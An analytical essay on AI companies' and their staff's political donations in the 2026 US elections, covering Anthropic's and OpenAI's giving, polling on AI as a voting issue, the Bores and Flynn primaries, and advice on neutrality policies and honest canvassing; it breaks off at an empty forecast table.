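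Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC in May. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) points out that his donation carried no ban on electoral use. His gift and those of five employees came to $3.15 million, more than 90% of what the super PAC raised that quarter. The super PAC passed nearly everything it raised to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was spending heavily on Alex Bores, according to Axios. Amodei's money very probably went to the New York race, although Anthropic's restriction kept the company's own money out of it.

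The company also registered its own PAC, AnthroPAC, on 3 April. Employees fund it voluntarily and may each give up to $5,000 a year. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) describes it as a way for the company to contribute to campaigns, while the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* describes it as a way for employees to do so. Bloomberg Government's description is more useful for judging neutrality because, although employees provide the money, a board with members from both parties oversees it, Anthropic's own treasurer signed the registration, and the PAC is meant to back candidates who share the company's aims on federal AI policy. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have similar PACs.

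By October AnthroPAC had received 384 contributions, worth $360,074, according to Transformer's tracker of federal filings. It had given $15,000 to each of the two Democratic and two Republican committees that run the parties' House and Senate campaigns, and about $1,000 each to some legislators from both parties. This is a good record of even-handedness between the parties, but it does not make Anthropic neutral on AI policy. Describing the PAC's gifts as the private choices of Anthropic's staff would also be misleading.

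Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*, reported that Anthropic was preparing for the 2028 presidential election by hiring someone to educate candidates of both parties about AI "on equal terms". The same team will run the company's political funding programme. Bruce Freed, head of the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that wants companies to disclose more of their political spending, said he had not seen such a formal programme before. He read it as an attempt to shape or stave off regulation. Even if Anthropic does treat candidates equally, a campaign that gets a briefing and a cheque from the same office may not see them as separate. Anthropic could put the briefings and the funding in different departments and publish the briefing material.

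An Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that "Anthropic employees make their own political donations as private citizens" and decide for themselves how to take part. That is a fair description of a researcher's $3,500 donation to Bores. It is less convincing for the chief executive's $1 million donation, and it doesn't apply to AnthroPAC.

### Counting everyone's money as the company's

Some critics make no distinction between a company and the people connected with it. The Washington Examiner, for example, counted $174 million in gifts to Democrats from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its board members and investors. Amodei gave about $214,000 of that, or roughly 0.1%. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, had given more than $20 million before he joined the board in 2025. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX, gave $5.6 million to help elect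 Joe Biden in 2020, a year before he invested in Anthropic.

The total is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic wanted from politicians. It does show that many of the company's richest backers favour one party, which a Republican official may reasonably want to know. An employer cannot correct this imbalance with a staff policy, but it can choose a more varied board.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms. It names OpenAI as a donor, although OpenAI says it has given nothing to super PACs and the large gifts came from its president, Greg Brockman. The center is asking whether a few people with a financial stake in AI have too much influence over the laws that govern it, and the answer hardly depends on whether Brockman pays from his own account or the company's.

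Even small donations can cast doubt on an employer's neutrality. In August 2026, while the Massachusetts legislature was negotiating AI rules that Anthropic supported, the company's employees gave nearly $10,000 to Ron Mariano, the Speaker of the state House, and about $9,000 to the chairman of its budget committee, according to NewBostonPost's *Anthropic Employees Give Ron Mariano Nearly $10,000* (2026). Massachusetts limits a person's gifts to one candidate to $1,000 a year, so about ten employees must have given to Mariano that month. They may all have acted independently. But because both recipients could advance or block the rules, it is not enough for Anthropic to say that its employees gave as private citizens. It would need to say whether anyone on its policy team had suggested the donations.

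Critics can also explain a gift to the other party as company strategy. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, gave $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016 and $2,900 to Carrick Flynn in 2022. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) reports that in 2026 he gave $250,000 to a super PAC that supports Republican Senate candidates and $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. An earlier article, *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026), called the change "conveniently timed". Brown's wife had begun donating to Republicans in April, while Anthropic was trying to repair relations with the Trump administration.

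The timing is suggestive, but people change their politics, and Shultz has no evidence that the company asked for the donations. If people read donations to Democrats as ideology and donations to Republicans as opportunism, no pattern of donations will satisfy everyone. Employers are better off defending their rules for employee donations than the balance of those donations between parties.

### Whether AI safety becomes a party cause

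Other people's donations may harm even organisations that stay out of elections. If Republican officials come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, they may dismiss an evaluator's warning about a dangerous model as a partisan attack, even if the evaluator's staff have never made a political donation.

The donation records give critics some grounds for doubting Anthropic's neutrality. Transformer's tracker lists seven candidates who received money from Anthropic employees. All are Democrats, and together they received about $780,000, compared with $105,000 for the super PAC in Public First's network that backs Republicans. Amodei endorsed Harris in 2024. David Sacks, when he was the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was using talk of danger to get rules that would suit it.

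Much of this has an innocent explanation. Democrats wrote the best-known state laws on frontier AI, and Bores and Scott Wiener ran in safe Democratic seats, where a donation could not hurt the Republicans. But the same donors also gave about $190,000 to Manny Rutinel, who was seeking a Republican-held seat in Colorado. A Republican strategist has good reason to see that as help for the Democrats.

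The AI industry's political money doesn't clearly favor either party. Leading the Future backs candidates from both, but Fortune reported at its launch that it would follow Sacks's position on regulation, and its largest donors include a couple who gave as much to Trump's super PAC as they gave the group. Voters are less divided than donors, and polls consistently find that supporters of both parties want more safeguards, according to Transformer.

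Public First Action has tried to avoid a party label by working with both parties from the start. In July it began a $15 million project to win over Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Its Republican co-founder, Chris Stewart, says that protecting children and workers and keeping advanced technology from China "are not partisan issues". The project could help if it results in Republican legislators sponsoring their own AI bills. Advertisements alone may achieve less, since opponents can point out that the network's largest effort so far was for a Democrat in Manhattan.

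Advocates could also decide to align their cause with a party. A party that adopts a cause can pass laws on it when it wins, while a cause that no party adopts may never become a priority. Alignment is a reasonable choice for a group that wants a particular law by a particular year, but a bad one for an evaluator or a fellowship, which has to keep working after the next change of government. These employers therefore have reason to keep some distance from political groups whose aims they share, to decline joint events with them in an election year, and to brief legislators of both parties on the same findings at the same time.

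### A charity and its advocacy arm

Many organisations split in two to try to get the benefits of both neutrality and political work. A 501(c)(3) charity does the research and education, and a 501(c)(4) sister organisation lobbies and, if it wishes, endorses candidates. The Center for AI Safety, for example, has the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed.

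A charity and its sister advocacy group need separate boards, bank accounts and records, although some people may sit on both boards. They can share an office and staff if the advocacy group pays its full share of the cost. A policy director might spend three days a week on the charity's research and two on the advocacy group's lobbying, and record the split on a timesheet. The charity may give the advocacy group a grant for education or a limited amount of lobbying, but the agreement must rule out electoral use, and someone has to check that the group complies.

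This satisfies the law, but it does less to earn public trust. Few people outside the field know the difference between a charity and its "Action Fund", especially if both have the same director. Even CNN, in its report on Anthropic's first gift, confused a nonprofit with the super PACs tied to it. A legislator whom the advocacy group has just opposed is unlikely to welcome the charity's researchers merely because the charity has a different tax status.

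The arrangement therefore suits a research and advocacy organisation that wants to lobby more than a charity may. The sister group can lobby without endorsing candidates, and it should probably promise not to endorse any if the charity's access matters. An evaluator has more to lose and should avoid having a political sister group. Employees who want to elect candidates can start a separate group with its own name, leaders and donors, as Carson and Stewart did.

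### Judging whether a gift is personal

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases suggest that when an employer says it has nothing to do with a political donation, outsiders ask who gave and how much, whether the cause overlaps with the employer's interests, who controls the money, and whether colleagues who disagree are just as free to act.

| Gift | Donor's position | Amount | Overlap with employer's interests | Who controls the money | Is it believable as personal? |
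|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Brockmans to Leading the Future | President of OpenAI and his wife | $25 million so far | Very large | The network's leaders; funders may have a say | Hardly |
| Amodei to Public First | Chief executive of Anthropic | $1 million | Very large | A super PAC tied to a group the company funds | Hardly |
| Employees to AnthroPAC | All ranks, including founders | Up to $5,000 each a year | Very large | The company's own PAC | No |
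| Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe to the Guardrails Alliance | Research engineer at OpenAI | $200,000 | Runs against his president's politics | An independent super PAC | Yes |
| An evaluator's engineer to Bores | Junior employee | $3,500 | Some | The candidate | Yes, if he has no part in related findings |

A donor's position matters most when the gift concerns the employer's own business. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave $7,000 to a fund supporting Senator Mark Warner in 2025, according to Gizmodo, and OpenAI did not need to publish a statement about it. The Brockmans' gift is much harder to treat as a private matter because of its size. A commenter on a Transformer article calculated that their $50 million pledge was 10,000 times the most that one employee may give AnthroPAC in a year.

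Amodei gave far less than the Brockmans, but his gift was closer to his company's own political giving, because Anthropic has given $40 million to the nonprofit behind the super PAC he supported, whereas OpenAI has given nothing to Leading the Future. Freed told Fearn that boards should consider the risk to a company's reputation when executives' political gifts overlap with its business or its interest in regulation, which would apply to both companies.

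OpenAI does best on the freedom to disagree. Seven of its employees funded a group that exists partly to counter the company's president, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, took this as a sign that staff felt able to oppose their leaders. The donations are good evidence that some did, but they don't show how many others kept quiet. Anthropic's rules are much the same, but Pho and Waldron found its workers and executives "walking in lockstep". Nobody can tell how Anthropic would treat a safety researcher who gave $200,000 to Leading the Future, because none has done so yet.

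### What to put in writing

OpenAI's June statement also serves as a short policy on political activity. It gives every employee the same freedom to donate and advise, says that they speak only for themselves, and promises openness if the company itself starts to donate. But it does not resolve the two matters that had caused the trouble. It sets no extra rules for executives, and it does not say whether the person who runs the company's lobbying may help set up a political group.

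A policy for an evaluator, charity, think tank or fellowship should settle at least the following:

- Which rules apply to everyone, such as those on working time, email accounts and the organisation's name, and which apply only to people who lead it, sign its findings, choose its grantees or place its fellows.
- What work people hand over after they donate to, endorse or advise a campaign. An evaluator might decide that anyone who has given more than $1,000 to a candidate or group campaigning on AI will not lead tests of models from companies that fund either side until six months after the election.
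- What people must tell the organisation. It needs to know about activity that bears on someone's current work, but a full list of everyone's donations would be intrusive and would do a lot of harm if it leaked.
- Whether leaders may give to political groups that work on AI, and if they may, who on the board hears about it beforehand.
- Whether staff may advise political groups as well as candidates, and whether that includes helping to found one.
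- How the organisation describes its own gifts, if it makes any. The announcement should state every restriction on the money.
- Who may grant an exception, and who answers questions from the press.

California, where many of these employers are based, largely forbids employers to control their employees' politics. A policy there should govern who does which work rather than who may donate, and a lawyer should review any limit on what leaders may give. Recusals are hard for a small organisation to manage. If only two people can run a particular test and both have donated, bringing in an outside reviewer is more realistic than replacing them.

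An employer can test a draft policy by swapping the candidates. If the policy lets a researcher take a week off to canvass for Bores, it has to let her colleague take a week off to canvass for a candidate Leading the Future supports. If managers would find the second request much harder to approve, the organisation is less neutral than it says, and it should either change its habits or stop claiming to be neutral. It should settle and publish the policy before an election year starts, because a rule introduced mid-race will look like a response to one candidate.

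### When an employee's politics become news

Suppose an evaluator is about to publish a critical report on a model from a company whose president funds the opposition to Bores. One of the evaluator's engineers has given Bores $3,500, and a reporter calls to ask whether the donation and the report are connected.

The evaluator should find out what happened before commenting. The amount and date of the donation are in the federal database. The manager can check whether the engineer worked on the report, used any of the organisation's resources or asked colleagues to donate. The evaluator should tell the engineer about the call straight away and show him the reply before sending it, since strangers may soon write to him.

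If the donor had no part in the report, a short answer is enough: "One of our engineers gave $3,500 to Alex Bores's campaign last October. Our published policy lets staff donate to any candidate. He did not work on this report." A reporter can check each of these sentences. Adding that the evaluator's staff have no political views, or that nobody else there has donated, would be a mistake because another entry in the database could disprove it the next day. OpenAI ran into this difficulty when it said not only that it had not paid for Leading the Future, but also that it could not see into the group's operations.

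If the engineer did work on the report, the evaluator should say so and ask someone outside the organisation to repeat the tests he handled. If the check takes longer than a few days, the evaluator should delay publication unless the findings point to an urgent danger. The results may well hold up, and if they do, the evaluator can publish them with the reviewer's name. It should also admit that it should have asked about conflicts of interest earlier.

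The evaluator should not punish him for a lawful donation or hint that he regrets it. Doing so may be illegal, depending on the state, and it would teach his colleagues to hide their own donations. If he broke a rule, for instance by sending a fundraising link from his work account, the manager should deal with that breach and describe it accurately.

When a story is about the executive director, the chair of the board should respond and decide who will approve the report, because neither the director nor anyone who reports to her can credibly judge her conduct. The board should record its decision, since it will have to apply the same standard when the next donor supports the other side.

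## Making AI risk a campaign issue

An AI safety professional who joins a campaign has to decide what to tell voters. Most voters agree with her that AI needs rules, but they will probably choose a candidate for other reasons.

### Agreeing with a policy and voting on it

An opinion affects someone's vote only if it matters more to them than the other differences between the candidates. How much an issue matters to voters is called its salience. A voter may want strict AI laws and still choose a candidate for his housing plans, or because he seems likely to stand up to President Trump. Supporting strict AI laws also gives a candidate no advantage if all the other candidates support them, and rivals have good reason to adopt a popular policy.

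Support for AI regulation is broad. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

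Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults in the same week. Of these, 91% considered guardrails on AI important, and 86% wanted independent safety standards even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The result on standards is more impressive because the question included a drawback.

Polls on how much the issue matters to voters give much lower numbers, and these depend heavily on the question. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked likely voters to pick "the most important issue that Congress should make a top priority" from a list of 23. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) asked people, without giving them a list, to name the one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. In October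 AP-NORC let people name several issues as among the most important for their vote. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to guess which three issues would matter most to voters.

| Poll in 2026 | Who answered | Share naming AI | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, 5–14 May: one issue from a list | 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts | 1% | Inflation and the cost of living, 16% |
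| Pew Research Center, 6–12 July: one issue in their own words | Registered voters | Less than 4% | The economy, 29% |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October: several issues allowed | 1,119 adults | 35% | The economy, 85% |
| Punchbowl News, April: a guess at voters' top three | Senior congressional staff | 6%, including data centres | Inflation and the cost of living, 93% |

The 1% and 35% figures can both be right because about a third of adults will call AI important if they can also name the economy, health care and the war with Iran, but hardly anyone puts it ahead of all of those. When Navigator let voters add a second choice, AI's share rose only to 2%. Some of the difference between the polls may reflect a real rise in concern between May and October, but the polls asked different questions, so they don't show how much.

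On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

A small share of voters can still matter in a close primary. Neyman expected 90,000 voters in New York's 12th district, so 1% voting on AI alone would have been 900 people. They would have helped Alex Bores only if they saw a clear difference between him and his rivals. Manhattan Democrats are also not typical of voters in competitive districts.

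Voters have not settled on a party to trust with AI either. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican edge in a September New York Times/Siena poll. A candidate of either party could therefore win voters' trust on AI, but has to earn it with a record or a plan rather than a party label.

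### Catastrophes, jobs, children and electricity bills

A candidate who campaigns on AI may be talking about any of several problems, and a law that addresses one may do nothing about the others. The RAISE Act, for example, deals with catastrophes but not with job losses, the harm chatbots can do to children, or electricity bills.

Catastrophic risk is the hardest of these to find in the polls. The question about human control comes closest, but people can agree with it without having thought about extinction or biological weapons. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people relate to *The Terminator*, in which robots kill people, but his own main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

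Many voters share that worry. In a Fox News poll published in April, 56% thought AI mostly hurt job creation in the United States and 21% thought it helped (Balara 2026, *Fox News Poll*). In the September AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Jobs are the easier issue to campaign on, because voters can picture losing one.

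Campaigners tend to discuss children's safety by describing the experiences of particular families. Bores told NOTUS, in *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026), that when a child becomes obsessed with a chatbot, "that's not political, that's just a problem that needs to be solved". A law on this problem would regulate products already on sale, while catastrophic-risk laws are mostly about what the most powerful models might do.

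In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% of respondents said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern, 24% said blackouts and 21% said job losses. 37% would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 to their monthly energy bill, and 12% if it added $50.

Quinnipiac found much stronger opposition, with 72% against an AI data centre in their community and 21% in favour. In a Gallup survey from 1 to 19 October, 30% of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran.

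On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. These votes are better evidence than polls of how people feel about data centres, because they had real consequences. But advocates would be wrong to present them as a mandate for safety testing or other laws on catastrophic risk, because opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, which are concerns about data centres whatever they are used for.

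### How the attacks made AI Bores's main issue

Neyman had expected Bores to say little about AI in his campaign because so few voters cared about it. But in November 2025, Leading the Future declared him its main target. By April the group had spent about $2.5 million on attack ads, and Bores had arguably made AI his top issue, according to *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*.

The attacks let journalists write about AI billionaires spending millions to stop one state legislator, which was an easier story to tell than the contents of the RAISE Act. National newspapers covered it, and some also covered Bores's policies, which is unusual for a first-time candidate for Congress. Neyman thought the attacks had raised Bores's chances of winning. Izaguirre (2026), in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*, likewise wrote that they seemed to have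 elevated his campaign. Neither could know how Bores would have done without them. AI probably became prominent in Manhattan more because of the fight over money than because voters there had grown more afraid of the technology.

Opponents mostly criticized Bores for whom he had worked for and who was helping him. His years at Palantir were an obvious target in a Democratic primary, although he says he quit over the company's immigration work. It was an awkward subject for Leading the Future to raise because one of its backers, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. Think Big, Leading the Future's super PAC for Democratic races, also ran an ad claiming that corporate interests had "bought and sold" Bores.

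At a televised debate on 4 June, Bores's rival Micah Lasher said Bores was telling voters "half the story" by talking about the AI company trying to defeat him but not about Anthropic, which Lasher said was spending a million dollars to elect him. Another rival, President Kennedy's grandson Jack Schlossberg, called Bores's plans for AI regulation "a dream come true" for technology companies, saying the plans would give the companies too much control.

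Lasher got a detail wrong, because Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using its gift on elections. But Anthropic's chief executive and several employees had given their own money to super PACs that helped Bores. By the week of the primary, Public First's network had spent roughly $12 million on him, according to NOTUS. A voter who wanted a candidate with no help from anyone in the AI industry had a fair reason to hesitate about Bores.

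Bores answered by citing his record, telling NOTUS that he had passed "the strongest AI safety law in the country" despite an executive order from President Trump. That description is generous, since Governor Hochul had secured changes that brought the act closer to California's. A canvasser for his campaign tried to reassure a voter who thought the act too burdensome by explaining how light-touch it was. The two claims are compatible, because other states had done so little, but a campaign that uses each with a different audience should expect someone to compare them.

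He also proposed an "AI dividend", which would pay Americans directly if AI displaced workers on a large scale. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* says the money would come from a modest tax on AI use, public shares in the leading AI companies, and tax changes to discourage investment in AI that reduces work. Some of it would pay for job training and independent oversight of AI. Bores compared the plan to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. The same argument is common in favor of preparing for AI catastrophes, but Bores applied it to job loss, which voters already worried about.

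Another advertisement for Bores featured the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Some of the advertising supporting him was about the attacks on him. In one commercial shown during the June debate, a robotic voice posing as the super PAC attacking Bores said that "Trump's megadonors" were paying for it. The next commercial presented him as a champion of the working class.

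### The industry's message

Leading the Future wants one national framework for AI instead of a different law in each state. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, told NOTUS that such a framework would create jobs for American workers, help the country "win the race against China" and include "strong guardrails that protect the safety of kids, users, and communities". The group's advertisements against Bores hardly used this message.

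There is a reasonable case for this. A company usually offers the same AI model in every state, so it may have to satisfy several sets of definitions, deadlines and reporting rules for one product. A large company can more easily afford the lawyers for that than a start-up can. Congress is also better placed than a state legislature to weigh national security and competition with China.

The usual reply is that Congress has passed no such law. If it blocked state laws first and wrote its own rules later, companies might face no binding rules in the meantime. *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an Ipsos poll in which 63% of Americans wanted the federal government to play a stronger role in governing AI. Both sides can quote that figure, because it doesn't show whether people would give up their state's law to get a federal one.

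Guardrails are the most popular of the group's themes. In the September AP-NORC poll, about half of adults considered promoting innovation highly important for the government's approach to AI, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China, compared with eight in ten for human control. Republicans cared more than Democrats about China and economic growth, so the message probably works better in Republican primaries.

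Both networks therefore promise safety, jobs and protection for children. But they disagree about how strict a federal law should be and what should happen to state laws, which is hard to explain in a thirty-second advertisement. That may be one reason so much of the advertising in Manhattan was about who could be trusted and who was paying.

### What worked on the street

An experienced canvasser for Bores described four conversations to Smith, the volunteer who estimated how many votes an hour of canvassing wins. The canvasser guessed how likely each person was to vote for Bores before and after the conversation.

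| Voter | What the canvasser talked about | Chance of choosing Bores |
|---|---|---|
| A woman put off by Palantir and Anthropic | Both subjects, in detail, for about ten minutes | 10% → 60% |
| A young progressive who knew nothing about the race | Bores's positions, and the billionaires paying for attacks on him | 30% → 85% |
| About six voters, in separate conversations | A major Trump donor was funding the attacks on Bores | 45% → 70% |
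| A man who thought the RAISE Act too burdensome | What the act requires | 5% → 30% |

The conversations about the Trump donor took about thirty seconds each. The canvasser told voters that this donor was paying for a $10 million campaign against Bores, while no Republicans were spending against his opponents. Some voters replied that they had heard enough. The canvasser guessed that these conversations gained 50 percentage points a minute, compared with five for the one about Palantir and Anthropic. These are only impressions, and people may agree with a stranger to end a conversation, but a tenfold difference is large enough that the ranking is probably right.

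None of these descriptions mentions catastrophic risk. The only voter who raised AI policy opposed the law. The canvasser softened his view by describing the law as modest, but still put the chance that this voter would choose Bores at only 30%. Another Bores volunteer wrote a post arguing that voters are surprisingly open to discussing the risk. But voters may discuss a subject without basing their vote on it, and a canvasser trying to win as many votes per hour as possible will soon learn to mention the donor.

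### Leading with something else

Suppose an AI safety researcher canvasses for Bores because she fears that advanced AI could kill everyone. She tells a voter about Trump's donor, and the voter promises to vote for Bores but never learns her reason for canvassing. Has she been honest with the voter?

There is a good case that an AI safety researcher canvassing for a candidate can fairly tell voters that Trump donors are funding the attacks on the candidate, even if she volunteered because of AI. The claim is true, since Greg Brockman and his wife, who fund Leading the Future, gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC. It is also relevant, since people can judge an attack better if they know who paid for it. A member of Congress votes on hundreds of matters besides AI, and a considerate canvasser talks about the ones that concern the person in front of her. A nurse who volunteers because of hospital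 funding isn't expected to raise hospitals first with every voter. The researcher is also speaking for the candidate, who does oppose those donors.

People on the safety side complain that Leading the Future opposed Bores over AI regulation but talked to voters about something else. A researcher who thinks that was deceptive should be uneasy about doing the same for the other side. A reputation for this would also hurt her field, because people in AI safety ask the public to believe warnings that few can check, and critics already accuse them of using fear to serve hidden interests. A commenter on Neyman's April update called Leading the Future's advertisements disingenuous and argued that having the truth on one's side "generally has good second-order effects", but the safety side would lose that advantage if it also hid its reasons.

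A legislator who campaigns on other issues and wins because voters dislike his opponents' donors cannot tell his colleagues that the public elected him to prevent an AI catastrophe. If canvassers never mention the risk, it also stays a low priority for voters, and the next safety candidate has to campaign on something else too.

The donor pitch is true but can still mislead. Someone who hears only that AI money is funding attacks on Bores may conclude that no AI money supports him. Lasher complained that this was half the story, and on this point he was right. A canvasser who mentions who funds the attacks should be ready to explain who funds her own side, and she should do so without being asked if the voter plainly thinks Bores has no such backers.

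It seems fair for a canvasser to open with any true reason likely to matter to the voter, as long as she does not hide her own reason for supporting the candidate. She might say, "I work on AI safety and I like the law Bores wrote, but what matters most to you?" That takes five seconds, leaves her employer out of it and lets the voter choose the subject. If he asks whether she really thinks AI could kill people, she should say yes. If he wants to talk about electricity bills, she can describe what Bores would do about them, but she should not suggest that the RAISE Act would lower them.

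A campaign manager could reasonably object that most voters did not ask about this subject, and that may be a good reason for an ordinary volunteer to leave it out. But a researcher whose job is to give honest warnings about dangerous models could lose more by seeming evasive than the campaign would gain from a slightly shorter conversation.

### Outside a Manhattan primary

The pitch about Trump's donors would not have worked in a Republican primary. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who ran for governor of Tennessee in 2026, made a conservative case for AI rules. In 2025 she led the Senate effort to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, arguing that the ban would let large technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. Her argument suits a state with a large music industry and a party that distrusts both Silicon Valley and federal control. Bores and Blackburn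 both wanted states to be able to regulate AI and presented technology companies as the opponent, but they promised to protect different people.

Her argument did not centre on catastrophic risk either. Republicans are as keen as Democrats to keep AI under human control, according to AP-NORC, so a candidate could probably raise the issue with them. A warning about the pace of development would divide them more. Kelly Opp, a Republican in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that AI's speed "doesn't really bother me", though she worried that people would overuse AI and become lazy.

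In a general election, most voters choose their party's candidate, so any single issue changes fewer votes. Scott Wiener's race in San Francisco was an exception because his opponent was also a Democrat. AI figured in the race because Wiener had written SB 53 and his record had attracted donors. Voters could reward or punish him for that record without changing parties, although many knew him better for his work on housing.

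The Guardrails Alliance campaigned in October against candidates backed by the AI industry, trying to bring the argument about money into races between the parties. Voters could respond to that message without having a view on how companies should test their models.

The two larger networks mostly stayed away from such districts. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that they spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) for or against Bores. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centres and feared for its jobs. That may be part of the reason, but a group that wants friends in both parties also has little to gain from helping to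 decide which of them controls the House, and it costs less to punish a candidate as a warning to others in a primary.

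## What the 2022 and 2026 races showed

People in AI safety and effective altruism donated to and volunteered for candidates in two Democratic primaries, one in Oregon in 2022 and Alex Bores's in Manhattan in 2026, and both candidates lost.

### Carrick Flynn's primary in Oregon

Carrick Flynn was a researcher who had co-founded GovAI, a group that studies how to govern AI, and had written about superintelligence with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2022 he ran for Congress in Oregon's new 6th district, campaigning mainly on preventing pandemics. He had grown up in the area but had moved back only in 2020, and he had never held office.

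Most of the money behind him came from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose crypto exchange FTX had not yet failed. Bankman-Fried funded a super PAC called Protect Our Future, which spent about $10 million on the race. A local Democratic organiser recalled more advertising than the area had ever seen, often three spots in an hour of television. The state legislator Andrea Salinas had about $1 million in super PAC support.

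Salinas won with about 37% of the vote. Flynn came second of nine with about 18%, or some 13,000 votes, so the super PAC spent nearly $800 for each vote he received. Each vote gained through the advertising must have cost more, because some people would have voted for him without it.

Flynn's supporters and the local organiser drew different lessons. One supporter, writing as the result came in, was encouraged that a newcomer had come second despite handicaps that a better-prepared candidate could avoid, such as having voted in only two of the previous 30 elections. The supporter guessed that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a 20% chance of reaching Congress if they committed themselves to a community and practised speaking to voters. One race is weak evidence for that estimate, especially since Flynn got half as many votes as the winner and had $10 million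 of help that few candidates will get.

The organiser thought Flynn remained an enigma. His website said he had directed a billion dollars to health programmes, and voters asked her what he had actually done. His donation records listed fewer than ten Oregonians outside his family and about 450 contributions from other states, while Salinas received more than 750 contributions from Oregonians. The organiser believed the same money would have done more for pandemic prevention if donors had spent it on winning over Salinas, who was likely to take the seat anyway. Nobody tested that idea, but it applies to any race where the favourite is open to persuasion.

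Some supporters also misread a prediction market that gave Flynn and Salinas about a 50% chance each. They thought this meant the race would be close and a few more volunteers could decide it, but the final gap was 18 percentage points. Even odds can mean that two candidates are level or that nobody has good polls, and an extra vote is much less likely to change the result in the second case.

Opponents and the local press attacked Flynn's link to crypto money and mostly ignored his views on AI and effective altruism. FTX collapsed six months after the primary, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. A candidate with one dominant backer takes on that backer's reputation, including any damage from later revelations.

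### The vote in Manhattan

Bores had much of what Flynn lacked. He represented part of the district in the State Assembly and had a law to his name. On 23 June 2026 he came much closer to winning. With 94% of scanners reporting, PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026) gives these unofficial shares:

- Micah Lasher, 39.04%
- Alex Bores, 35.01%
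- Jack Schlossberg, 10.79%
- Nina Schwalbe, a public health leader, 7.09%
- George Conway, a former Republican turned critic of Trump, 6.09%

Bores lost by four percentage points, or about 3,600 votes if 90,000 people voted, as Neyman had expected. Smith's plan for a hundred full-time canvassers would have gained Bores 3,360 votes.

AI super PACs spent about $19.3 million for Bores and $8.2 million against him. Other published totals for the race range from $21 million to the more than $40 million reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The totals differ mainly because they cover different groups.

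| Total | What it covers | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million | The Leading the Future and Public First networks, for or against Bores | Sledge |
| $27 million | Those networks and other AI super PACs | Rogelberg |
| More than $40 million | All outside money, whatever its cause | Sataua |

Estimates of Public First's share also vary. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* put it at roughly $12 million in the week of the primary, and Sataua put it at about $15 million in November. Subtracting Leading the Future's spending from Sledge's total gives about $13 million. Later filings could explain why Politico's figure is the lowest, but not why Sledge and Sataua differ, since they published within a week of each other. One of them may have counted an allied group.

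Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, contributed $10 million in support of Lasher, according to Rogelberg. Together with Leading the Future's attacks, spending that helped Lasher came to about $18 million, against $19 million for Bores. Accounts of the primary as a $27 million fight between two AI camps, in which the side with more money lost, leave out the winner's largest known backer.

### How the forecasts did

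Neyman published his expectations in October 2025, before Leading the Future named Bores as its target, so readers can compare them with the result.

| Neyman's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
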